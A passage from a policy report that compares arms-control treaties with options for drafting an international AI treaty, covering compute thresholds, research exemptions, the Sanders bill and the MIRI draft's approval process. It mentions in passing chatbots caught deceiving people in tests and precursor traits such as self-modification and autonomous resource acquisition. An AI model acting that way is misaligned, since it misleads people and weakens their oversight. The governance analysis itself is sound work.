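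Even people who accepted field testing as the limit could disagree about individual projects. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* treated development as starting with testing, but also described a looser view in which development could run up to deployment. In 1988 the Defense Department defended a planned test of a space laser against rockets partly by arguing that the targets would accelerate downwards, whereas real missiles accelerate upwards. It also called an aircraft carrying an infrared sensor an "adjunct", because the treaty covered only devices that could substitute for a radar or another main component.

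#### An attempt to ban the research

The Soviet Union also tried to extend the limits to research. When arms talks opened in Geneva in March 1985, it sought a comprehensive ban on "space-strike arms" that would include research, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev asked for less, proposing to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years, but Reagan refused. Both proposals would have required a greater sacrifice from the United States, which was far more politically committed to the new technology. The first would also have been very hard to check because, according to Harbour, laboratory research is unverifiable.

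The best-known violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was a huge radar that American satellites found near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards. The United States declared the radar a violation in January 1984. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

Coyle and Rhinelander (2001) estimated in *National Missile Defense and the ABM Treaty* that the United States could do nearly a decade of useful development and testing before it needed to break the treaty. Work on components for mobile systems could start in laboratories and move to fixed test ranges. The George W. Bush administration withdrew anyway, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It had kept both superpowers from building nationwide defences for thirty years, but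 it had also allowed research that made withdrawal more attractive.

### Chemical weapons: research limited by weight

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans development and also judges mainly by purpose. States may use toxic chemicals for research, medicine, industry or protection against chemical attack, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". For the most dangerous substances, which include sarin and VX, the convention adds limits on quantity:

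- A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine. It does not have to declare this, and inspectors do not check it.
- A facility that makes between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for these purposes needs its government's approval, and the government must declare it and admit inspectors.
- Larger amounts may come only from one small, closely monitored facility in each country. No country may hold more than one tonne in total for all permitted purposes.

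Research on protection gets no exemption for small amounts and must take place at the country's single facility or at one other approved site, which may make up to 10 kilograms a year. The stricter rule makes sense because a country secretly making poison gas could best disguise the work as gas mask testing.

Research within these limits can still be dangerous. By common estimates, about 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill, so 100 grams contains 10,000 lethal doses. But an army would need tonnes, so the drafters accepted a risk of murder or terrorism, which national police could handle, and left inspectors free to look for preparations for war.

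The MIRI draft treaty on AI has a similar structure, with separate rules for small, medium and large training runs. But a lethal dose of VX is the same as it was in 1997, while algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability. An AI limit would therefore have to keep falling to cover the same capabilities. Limits on chemical quantities also don't restrict knowledge. None of them applied to the drug company's computer search that produced 40,000 toxic candidates, because it involved no synthesis.

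The convention partly makes up for this by combining a list with a general ban. Soviet chemists had secretly developed a family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, that the original list did not include. Russia could not lawfully make them as weapons, because the general ban covers any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, but routine declarations and inspections depend on the list. Members added the agents in 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. A treaty on AI research could likewise combine a broad prohibition for deliberate violations with a list that specialists revise for inspectors.

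The Chemical Weapons Convention has done much better than the Biological Weapons Convention, although governments have broken it. In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, its inspectorate, confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and Wasil and colleagues report that Syria lost some of its rights as a member. The convention has 193 members and remains in force.

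### Nuclear tests: a ban on the explosion alone

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets the limit at nuclear explosions. Each party undertakes "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". States may still design warheads, simulate them on computers and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. In the preamble, the parties express the hope that ending explosions will constrain the development of new weapons, but no article forbids that development.

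The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is unusually easy to check because it bans nuclear explosions, which can be detected from far away. Its monitoring system, with more than 300 planned facilities, measures vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and tests the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Very small explosions are harder to detect, and states have accused one another of conducting them.

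India refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, partly because the nuclear powers could go on improving their weapons in the laboratory. The objection had some merit. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, and it now maintains its warheads using simulations that draw on the results, which a country new to nuclear weapons would not have. A ban on large training runs might favour established AI developers in the same way, since they know from experience how results on small networks carry over to large ones.

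The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. States have nevertheless largely followed the treaty's ban on nuclear explosions. From the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 until the end of 2025, only North Korea announced a nuclear explosion.

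### Declaring nuclear research without forbidding it

In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting its declared material. The agency had concentrated on uranium and plutonium, so it could miss preparations that used neither. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in each country that accepts it.

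Under Article 2, a government must give the location and a general description of research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where the work involves no nuclear material. The duty covers work that the government funds, authorises or controls. For purely private projects, it covers only the most sensitive subjects, such as enrichment, and the government must make "every reasonable effort" to find out about these projects. Governments also report their plans for the next ten years, including planned research.

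Article 18 limits this duty to the development of processes and systems. It excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research" and work on subjects such as medical uses and environmental effects. A physicist can therefore study how isotopes behave without declaring the work, but a team designing a better centrifuge should be declared. This works reasonably well for enrichment because a theory needs years of engineering before it yields any material, whereas in AI a mathematical idea can become a working method in an afternoon.

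The IAEA does not routinely inspect all this research. It can ask for access, usually with 24 hours' notice, when a declaration looks incomplete or conflicts with other information. The host may shield commercial secrets. Evidence of a serious breach goes to the agency's board, which can refer the country to the Security Council.

South Korea's case shows most clearly what the protocol can do. In August 2004, a few months after its protocol came into force, the government disclosed that scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, about 200 milligrams. Older rules already required South Korea to declare the work because it used nuclear material, but the agency's earlier requests to visit the laser site had failed. The protocol required a new declaration, and the government had to survey its laboratories to prepare it. The board expressed serious concern but did not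 refer the case to the UN Security Council.

More than 140 countries have an additional protocol in force. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its own in 2021. The main lesson for AI is that states have agreed to tell inspectors about research they would never have agreed to stop. However, nuclear technology involves a small number of specialised institutions, and AI research may fit that description better at leading laboratories than at universities.

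### A ban on computer models

Section T of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers went much further. It barred Iran from "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". It also covered special detonators, high-speed cameras for studying explosions, and explosively driven neutron sources. A joint commission could approve the detonators and cameras for other purposes, under monitoring, but the ban on computer models had no exceptions.

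The negotiators knew what kind of weapons work they were looking for. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Much of the evidence about Iran's past weapons work came from other countries' intelligence services. Wasil and colleagues note that an Iranian opposition group had exposed the country's secret nuclear efforts in 2002.

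The text did not explain how anyone would check the ban. In 2017 the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, said that his agency's tools for Section T were limited. He pointed out that Iran had promised declarations or access in other parts of the deal, but he could find no such promise in Section T. The United States wanted the agency to verify compliance with the section, while Russia argued that this was outside the agency's mandate. Under Iran's additional protocol, inspectors could still ask to visit a suspicious site, but they would first need to know where to go, because a simulation can run on an ordinary-looking computer in any office.

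The deal ended before anyone resolved the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in 2025, and that October Iran declared all the deal's restrictions over. None of this shows whether Iran complied with the ban on models, and that uncertainty is a poor result for a clause meant to reassure rivals.

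Section T of the Iran nuclear deal is the closest precedent for prohibiting a kind of computation, but it covered a much narrower subject than AI research. A program that simulates a nuclear explosion has few innocent uses in a country that has renounced nuclear weapons. Iran was also under heavy sanctions. The five nuclear powers that joined the deal kept their own simulations.

### Legal review from the first study

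The law of war imposes the earliest duty, starting when a state studies a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies "in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon", so a defence ministry must make the assessment even if it is only studying an autonomous drone.

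Under this duty, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result or disclose that a review took place. It may continue to study a weapon whose use would be unlawful, unless another treaty forbids doing so. Only a minority of the parties are known to carry out reviews systematically. The United States has never ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

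Article 36 remains in force and would apply to AI that a party studies as a weapon or a method of warfare. It would not cover a company that trains a general-purpose model for sale, even if an army later adopted the model. Reviewers also need to know what the weapon will do, which may be unknown at the start of an AI project.

### Do treaties begin where rivals can see?

One hypothesis is that treaties begin to restrict work at the first stage that rivals can observe. The seven instruments give this hypothesis mixed support. If it is correct, an AI treaty would best start where development first becomes visible.

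| Instrument | Stage | Trigger | Means of checking | Outcome and present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Development | No peaceful purpose | Complaints to the Security Council; voluntary data | Large secret Soviet programme; in force |
| ABM Treaty, Article V | Late development | Field test of a mobile system | Satellites and other national means | Mostly held, despite disputes; ended in 2002 |
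| Chemical Weapons Convention | Development, with room for research | Purpose, plus limits of 100 g, 10 kg and 1 tonne | Declarations and inspections | Declared stockpiles gone, some serious violations; in force |
| Test-ban treaty | Testing | Any nuclear explosion | Global network of sensors | Widely observed; not in force |
| Model Additional Protocol | Applied research | Work on fuel-cycle processes | Declarations and access on request | South Korean disclosure in 2004; in force in over 140 countries |
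| Iran deal, Section T | Design | Use of a computer model of a nuclear explosive | No agreed method | Compliance unknown; Iran declared the deal over in 2025 |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Study | Study of a new weapon | Each state reviews itself | Patchy practice; in force |

These treaties set the limit at a stage the parties could observe, either on their own or with the treaty's help. The ABM Treaty is the clearest example, because Smith told the Senate that the difficulty of verifying laboratory work had influenced the definition of development. The test ban also fits, since an explosion is the first step in making a warhead that outsiders can reliably detect. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention needed the treaty's help. They created an inspectorate because rivals could not otherwise have seen a laboratory making 200 grams of sarin.

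The Biological Weapons Convention and Section T are clear exceptions, because both applied to work that rivals could not see. The powers that pressed for them also gave up relatively little. The United States had renounced biological weapons before the negotiations ended, and Section T restricted only Iran. The Additional Protocol and Article 36 reach research too, but they require a state only to report or review its work, not to stop it. Great powers have therefore accepted obligations at an early stage mainly when they had to give up little.

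A different explanation is that states protect the work they want to continue. Most of these treaties fit both explanations, because the superpowers wanted to keep their laser laboratories and warhead designers and also found them hard to monitor. The ABM Treaty's rules on fixed defences help to distinguish the two. Satellites could watch tests at the agreed ranges in New Mexico and Kazakhstan, but the treaty allowed them because both governments wanted to test. Rivals seem able to enforce a limit on each other only once the work is visible, and whether they set the limit that early depends on their interests. Seven cases, chosen because they address early work, are too few to prove this.

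For AI, the closest equivalent to a field test is a large training run, but it is harder to recognise. A satellite can photograph a rocket intercepting a missile, which is the restricted activity itself, whereas training looks the same from outside as ordinary use of a model. A limit on training would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment from the start, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. A limit on the research before training would be even harder to verify, because there is less to observe.

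## Writing the scope clause and its research exemption

A treaty's scope clause sets out which activities its obligations cover, and whose. In a treaty governing work done before a model's release, the research exemption can matter more than the main rule, because a broad exemption would leave the treaty with little to cover. Two European instruments on AI exempt most research and then bring some of it back into scope.

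### The Council of Europe's exemption

The Framework Convention applies to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems", and the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with it gives examples from planning and design to retirement. Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". For the company imagined earlier, the exemption would normally cover the idea, the experiments and the main training run. Internal deployment is less clear, because a model that only staff can use has arguably been made available for use.

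The exemption ends if "testing or similar activities" take place in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore depends on how a company tests a model, not on what the model can do. A company that tried out an unreleased recruitment model on real job applicants would probably lose the exemption, while one that tested a far more powerful model in-house on programming problems would probably keep it.

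The explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, says the drafters intended that systems which come out of exempt research and reach users should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to their design and development". This gives developers a reason to follow the rules from the start, but only if they plan to release the model. Governments still have mild commitments during exempt research under Article 13, which concerns safe innovation, and Article 25, which has them exchange information about risks, including those that arise in research.

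The convention also has two security exclusions. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The explanatory report adds that this holds whatever type of body does the work, so the exclusion can cover a private contractor as well as a ministry. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether, in wording that the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

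These exclusions make sense in a human-rights convention from an organisation with no mandate over defence. But they would defeat the purpose of a treaty between military rivals, because each government could exempt its most advanced project by moving it into a defence ministry.

### The EU's exemptions and its early notice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Because this exemption depends on purpose, it could cover a university's protein model indefinitely. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing (except in real-world conditions) and development of systems and models for any purpose, but only "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A commercial chatbot is covered only by Article 2(8), so its exemption ends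 at launch.

One duty in the Act can nevertheless arise during training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The preamble explains that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

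Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, the run would take about three months and would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day. The company would have to give notice by about day 17 at the latest, even if it had not foreseen passing 10^25 FLOP. It can continue training without permission, and it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

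Article 52 of the EU AI Act, which can require notice while a model is still being trained, fits awkwardly with Article 2(8), which exempts development before a model reaches the market. The most likely way to reconcile them is through the Act's definition of a provider, which refers to someone who places a model on the market. On that reading, a company must give notice during training if it plans to sell its model in the EU, but has a good argument that it need not if it plans to keep the model to itself. A treaty could borrow the timing of Article 52, but it would have to cover models whether or not their developers plan to market them.

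### The American duty to report planned training

The United States once required companies to report on AI models they had not yet trained. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told companies developing certain powerful models, or intending to, to report to the federal government on their "ongoing or planned activities" in training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The main threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was only 10^23. A company would therefore have had to report a protein model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but not a chatbot trained with forty times as much compute.

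In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that would look six months ahead. It never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the revocation among the ways American policy has increased the risk from advanced AI. The order did show that a government can ask about a training run before it starts. But it applied only to American companies, involved no inspectors, and was not meant to reassure a foreign government.

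### Five versions of one clause

Domestic debates tend to be about whether to regulate AI models or their uses, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds serious objections to both. A treaty on pre-release activity cannot wait for a harmful use, because a model has no customers before release. Drafters can define the treaty's scope by the purpose of the work, the capability of the model, the technique, the resources used or the type of organisation.

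Take the clause "No Party shall develop superintelligence". It has no definition of superintelligence and no point at which development begins, and a government could claim that it binds only the state's own laboratories. The last problem is easy to fix. Each version below begins "No Party shall develop, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to develop, ...", and then has to deal with three invented cases:

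- **An academic paper.** A university group publishes a training method that halves the compute needed for a given result. Its largest experiment used 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about nine days' work for sixteen H100s.
- **A drug-discovery model.** A company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on proteins and molecules. It predicts which compounds will bind to a target and can do nothing else.
- **A secret training run.** A company with government backing uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a general-purpose model in a data centre registered for cloud services, and tells nobody.

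| Basis | How the clause continues | Paper | Drug model | Secret run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "... an AI model intended to lead to superintelligence" | Allowed, unless the authors profess that aim | Allowed | Missed if the company hides its aim |
| Capability | "... an AI model that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains" | Allowed | Allowed | Covered if the model is good enough, but hard to prove before it exists |
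| Technique | "... an AI model by any method listed in the annex" | Caught if the annex lists its method | Wrongly caught if it uses a listed method | Missed if the method is new |
| Resources | "... an AI model using more than 10^24 FLOP of training compute" | Allowed | Wrongly caught | Covered |
| Organisation | "... an AI model, without approval, in an organisation that spends over $1 billion a year on AI" | Depends on the authors' employer | Depends on the model's owner | Missed if a small company conducts it |

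Hardly anyone who wants such a treaty would allow the secret run, and few would want to stop the drug model. The paper is harder to decide on because it may save hospitals money, but it also lets a developer who has to stay under 10^24 FLOP train a model that used to need twice that much compute.

#### Purpose

A purpose test does not cover the drug model and needs no revision when methods change. But the developer usually controls the evidence of purpose, so the test would catch companies that openly seek superintelligence and lead the rest to call it something else. Vocabulary is already a problem. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would use "superintelligence" for AI because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. If that usage were taken literally, most American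 AI companies would be pursuing the prohibited purpose.

Drafters could instead ban models that have no peaceful justification, as the Biological Weapons Convention does with biological agents. This test works fairly well for pathogens because making a vaccine doesn't require large quantities of them. It would rule out few AI models, because developers could point to paying customers to justify a general-purpose model of almost any size.

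#### Capability

A capability test comes closest to what people fear. But before training ends, inspectors can only forecast what the model will do, and afterwards the party may already have the model the treaty was meant to prevent.

Tests of a finished model can also be inconclusive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. The paper also quotes the British AI institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

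The comparison with humans needs its own definition. "Human performance" could mean that of the average adult, a competent professional or the best specialist in each field, and the meaning of "most domains" depends on who draws up the list. The lowest threshold might make models already on sale illegal, while the highest could leave a model lawful because it was poor at a few everyday tasks, even if it could transform warfare.

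#### Technique

A list of methods is the only one of the five tests that could cover the paper directly. It would also cover the drug model if that model used the paper's method, since biological and general-purpose models often share methods. It would miss the secret run if the company had invented a new method, as a well-funded secret project might. Specialists could update the list, as they did for Novichok nerve agents, but competitors would learn from every addition which unpublished methods were worth trying.

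Lists of forbidden methods also raise free-speech problems. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment to the US Constitution probably protects model algorithms but not weights. They regard classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow. A treaty does not override the Constitution, so an American negotiator could more safely promise to control weights than papers. The MIRI draft's article on restricted research faces this difficulty.

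#### Resources

A resource test is the easiest to apply because it requires no judgement about intentions or abilities. Its results depend heavily on the number. Scholefield and colleagues' review of proposed agreements gives thresholds that differ by a factor of 10,000, and the three cases fare very differently under them:

| Proposed threshold | Proposal | Cases above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti and Wasil | Paper, drug model, secret run |
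| 10^23 FLOP | Bilge | Drug model, secret run |
| 10^24 FLOP | Trager and colleagues | Drug model, secret run |
| 10^25 FLOP | PauseAI | Secret run |

The lowest threshold covers the university group only because of the compute its nine-day experiment used. The group would have been free to publish the same result if it had used a smaller network. No threshold on training compute regulates the paper according to its effect, since a method's importance has little to do with how much compute it takes to demonstrate.

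#### Organisation

States could instead regulate the few organisations able to build leading models. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does something similar with countries, giving states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 different duties from the rest. A regulator that supervises a whole company can also follow changes in its methods without needing a new definition each time.

The weakness is that people can move work between organisations. Assuming a round $2 an hour for each rented chip, the secret run would cost about $420 million, well under the $1 billion limit in the sample clause, so a new company that did nothing else would escape. Exempting universities or public laboratories would be riskier still. The Soviet Union, for example, put much of its germ-weapons work inside a nominally civilian organisation.

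### Combining the tests

None of the five handles all three cases, so a sensible clause would use different tests for different jobs. It might read:

1. No Party shall develop, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to develop, an AI model that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains.
2. Each Party shall notify the treaty's agency before any training run that it expects to exceed 10^24 FLOP, whoever conducts the run, and shall prevent the run from starting without the agency's approval.
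3. The agency shall approve a model that can work only in a single scientific field, unless it finds a specific danger.

The secret run would violate paragraph 2 as soon as it started without notice, so nobody would have to prove what the company intended or what its model could do. The drug model would face a delay but probably not a ban. Paragraph 1 would be hard to enforce on its own, but the agency could use it to decide what to look for, and it would still apply if someone found a way to reach superintelligence below the threshold.

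The combined clause has no exemption for "research" and does not need one, because work below 10^24 FLOP is free of the notice requirement whatever it is called. Similarly, a laboratory may make less than 100 grams of a nerve agent a year without declaring it. An exemption for work labelled "research" would invite disputes, since leading developers describe much of their work that way. An exemption that lasted until release, like those in Europe, would cover a secret training run for as long as the company did not release the model.

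The paper would still fall outside the scope clause. To cover it, drafters would need a separate rule on methods, which would raise problems with listing methods and with free speech. They could instead leave the paper uncovered and lower the threshold as methods improved, though each reduction would mean that more drug models needed approval.

### The Sanders bill

The most detailed recent attempt to ban superintelligence in law is a domestic US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It relies mainly on capability for its permanent ban and on resources for a temporary pause.

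Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. A system would qualify if its cognitive performance exceeded that of humans in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would ban building such systems as well as deploying them. It would also pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

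The sponsors' wording had been broader three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar issued with their announcement on 3 September, included in its definition systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Including systems that only match human performance makes a large practical difference. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so if Brockman was right, the earlier definition might have banned Astra on the day it went on sale.

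The bill also has a test for what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described the test as a ban on systems that display such characteristics, whereas Stan reports that the bill's official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign.

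If the list works as a ban, it could reach the drug-discovery model at the small company whose software proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, because that tool could help design chemical weapons, even though its training used far less than 10^25 operations. Casar presumably did not intend this, since he said he hoped AI would bring medical breakthroughs. The ban could also reach existing chatbots that researchers have caught deceiving people in tests. If the list is a warning sign instead, it would be useful for directing officials to models that deserve a closer look.

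The bill would require companies to submit plans before developing a model and obtain approval before deploying it publicly. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

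Even if the bill passed, it would bind only the United States. It would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Casar acknowledged that some people object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. The bill's definition would also matter abroad, because American negotiators would probably start from it.

### A treaty with conditions instead of a ban

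Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would use the resource test only to decide which models need scrutiny. Developers of models above a compute threshold would undergo audits of the models, their information security and their governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

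A mistake in the scope clause does less harm under this arrangement. If the drug-discovery model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to pay for an audit and wait, but can then continue. States could therefore accept a lower threshold than they would for an outright ban. However, the important decision moves from the clause to the auditors, who depend on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature. A government that distrusted the institutes would also have reason to fear that they might pause its companies and approve a rival's.

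Scholefield and colleagues find that most proposals for international agreements start from training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early example, and its main provision is a ban above an agreed amount. Other drafts have several levels. Tolga Bilge's would reserve development above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbid it to everyone above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would replace numbers with levels of risk, "tolerable" and "unacceptable". This avoids arbitrary figures, but two states could agree to it while interpreting its terms quite differently.

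A capability test can become too broad as models improve. The campaign group PauseAI's proposal covers models that its drafters would expect to exceed GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Many models now do, including some that run on a good personal computer, so the test would now cover a huge range of ordinary work. A fixed comparison with humans would go out of date more slowly than a comparison with a product.

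### The proposals in *Just Security*

International lawyers took up the subject in the autumn of 2026, when Koh and Walton argued in the online journal *Just Security* that warnings from the heads of AI companies demand urgent international legal efforts (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*). Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, which suggests that interest in a treaty has spread beyond AI specialists.

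Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Their approach regulates a process, whereas the Sanders bill's permanent ban concerns an end product. It is better suited to a treaty on pre-release activity because the process starts on a project's first day. The drafters would still have to define "frontier" using one or more of the same five tests.

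### Is AGI too vague to ban?

In *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a lawyer objects to proposals that define AGI as whatever might lead to human extinction, because a company cannot tell in advance whether its work is banned and a regulator cannot prove that it is until too late. The lawyer predicts that policymakers without a workable definition will resort to blunt measures such as compute caps, and that companies' lawyers will then find ways around them. The post proposes prohibiting precursor capabilities instead, as precisely as nuclear treaties restrict fissile material. It tentatively suggests acquiring resources autonomously and systematically deceiving people as examples.

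One reply is that campaigners can demand a ban on AGI and leave the details to drafters, as people do with most causes. The lawyer answered that legislators soon ask for specifics, and that the 1994 American ban on assault weapons supplied them by listing models, features and magazine sizes. The example supports both sides, because the law was precise enough to enforce, but manufacturers removed the listed features and sold very similar rifles.

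*What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, another LessWrong post, rejects the demand for exact wording and draws on nuclear history instead. It compares many current AI proposals to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which kept nuclear tests and waste out of Antarctica but did not limit the arms race. It argues that such agreements may be worthwhile but differ from one that would prevent a global catastrophe.

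The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better answer to the sceptics than either post. It forbids most states to manufacture nuclear weapons without defining "manufacture" or "nuclear weapon". Inspectors can still do their work because they rely on measurable quantities, such as the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. AI drafters could do the same, and some already have. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, names superintelligence in its preamble as the thing to prevent, and the MIRI draft uses FLOP for its main limit. Unlike the plutonium figure, a FLOP limit would need to be lowered regularly.

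The objection is strongest against criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a researcher facing 20 years in prison could reasonably ask which experiment would make a model exceed humans in "most" domains. Governments can accept more vagueness in a treaty because they can settle doubtful cases in a joint commission before anyone faces punishment. But each party must eventually turn the treaty into rules for its own companies, and those rules will need a numerical threshold or a list of what they cover.

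## Limiting large training runs in advance

Chips, unlike methods and data, leave a physical trace, so the MIRI draft can limit training runs before they start. It requires approval for runs of 10^22 FLOP or more and bans those above 10^24. The upper limit was already strict when MIRI proposed it in November 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025.

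Chips are traceable mainly because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory they use, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, though China is building its own supply chain. Finished chips are also easier to find when many are in one place. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

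### From an estimate to an approved run

A developer can estimate a training run's compute before the run starts. The usual formula is C = 6ND, which *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses for its own experiments. C is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these N counts only the weights in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

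An inspector can check the computation a company declares against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. If a company declares 10^23 FLOP but has booked enough chip time for 10^25, it would need to explain the difference.

Suppose a Brazilian company plans a Portuguese-language office assistant with 30 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about ten days on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent of top speed. Under the MIRI draft, the run would go like this:

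1. Brazil reports the run to the treaty's agency, the Coalition Technical Body, before it starts. The report includes the FLOP estimate, all the training code and all the training data, which agency staff examine under supervision.
2. American and Chinese inspectors go to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on the agency's approved list. Both must agree in writing before training begins, and either can refuse or demand changes. They may not take data or storage devices away.
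3. The company trains the model. It can make small changes that the agency approved in advance, as long as it reports them. The agency can ask for saved copies of the weights and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
4. The agency can test the finished model, partly to find out whether the thresholds are still low enough.

The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors, so approval could easily take longer than the training. It also gives the United States and China a veto over every other country's medium-sized models. Brazil might reasonably object to needing their approval for an office assistant. The two governments would also have to open their own companies' code to each other, and similar exposure has blocked arms agreements in the past. The approved list makes this somewhat easier to accept, because code that contains only known methods should contain few secrets,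 but the training data would still be sensitive.

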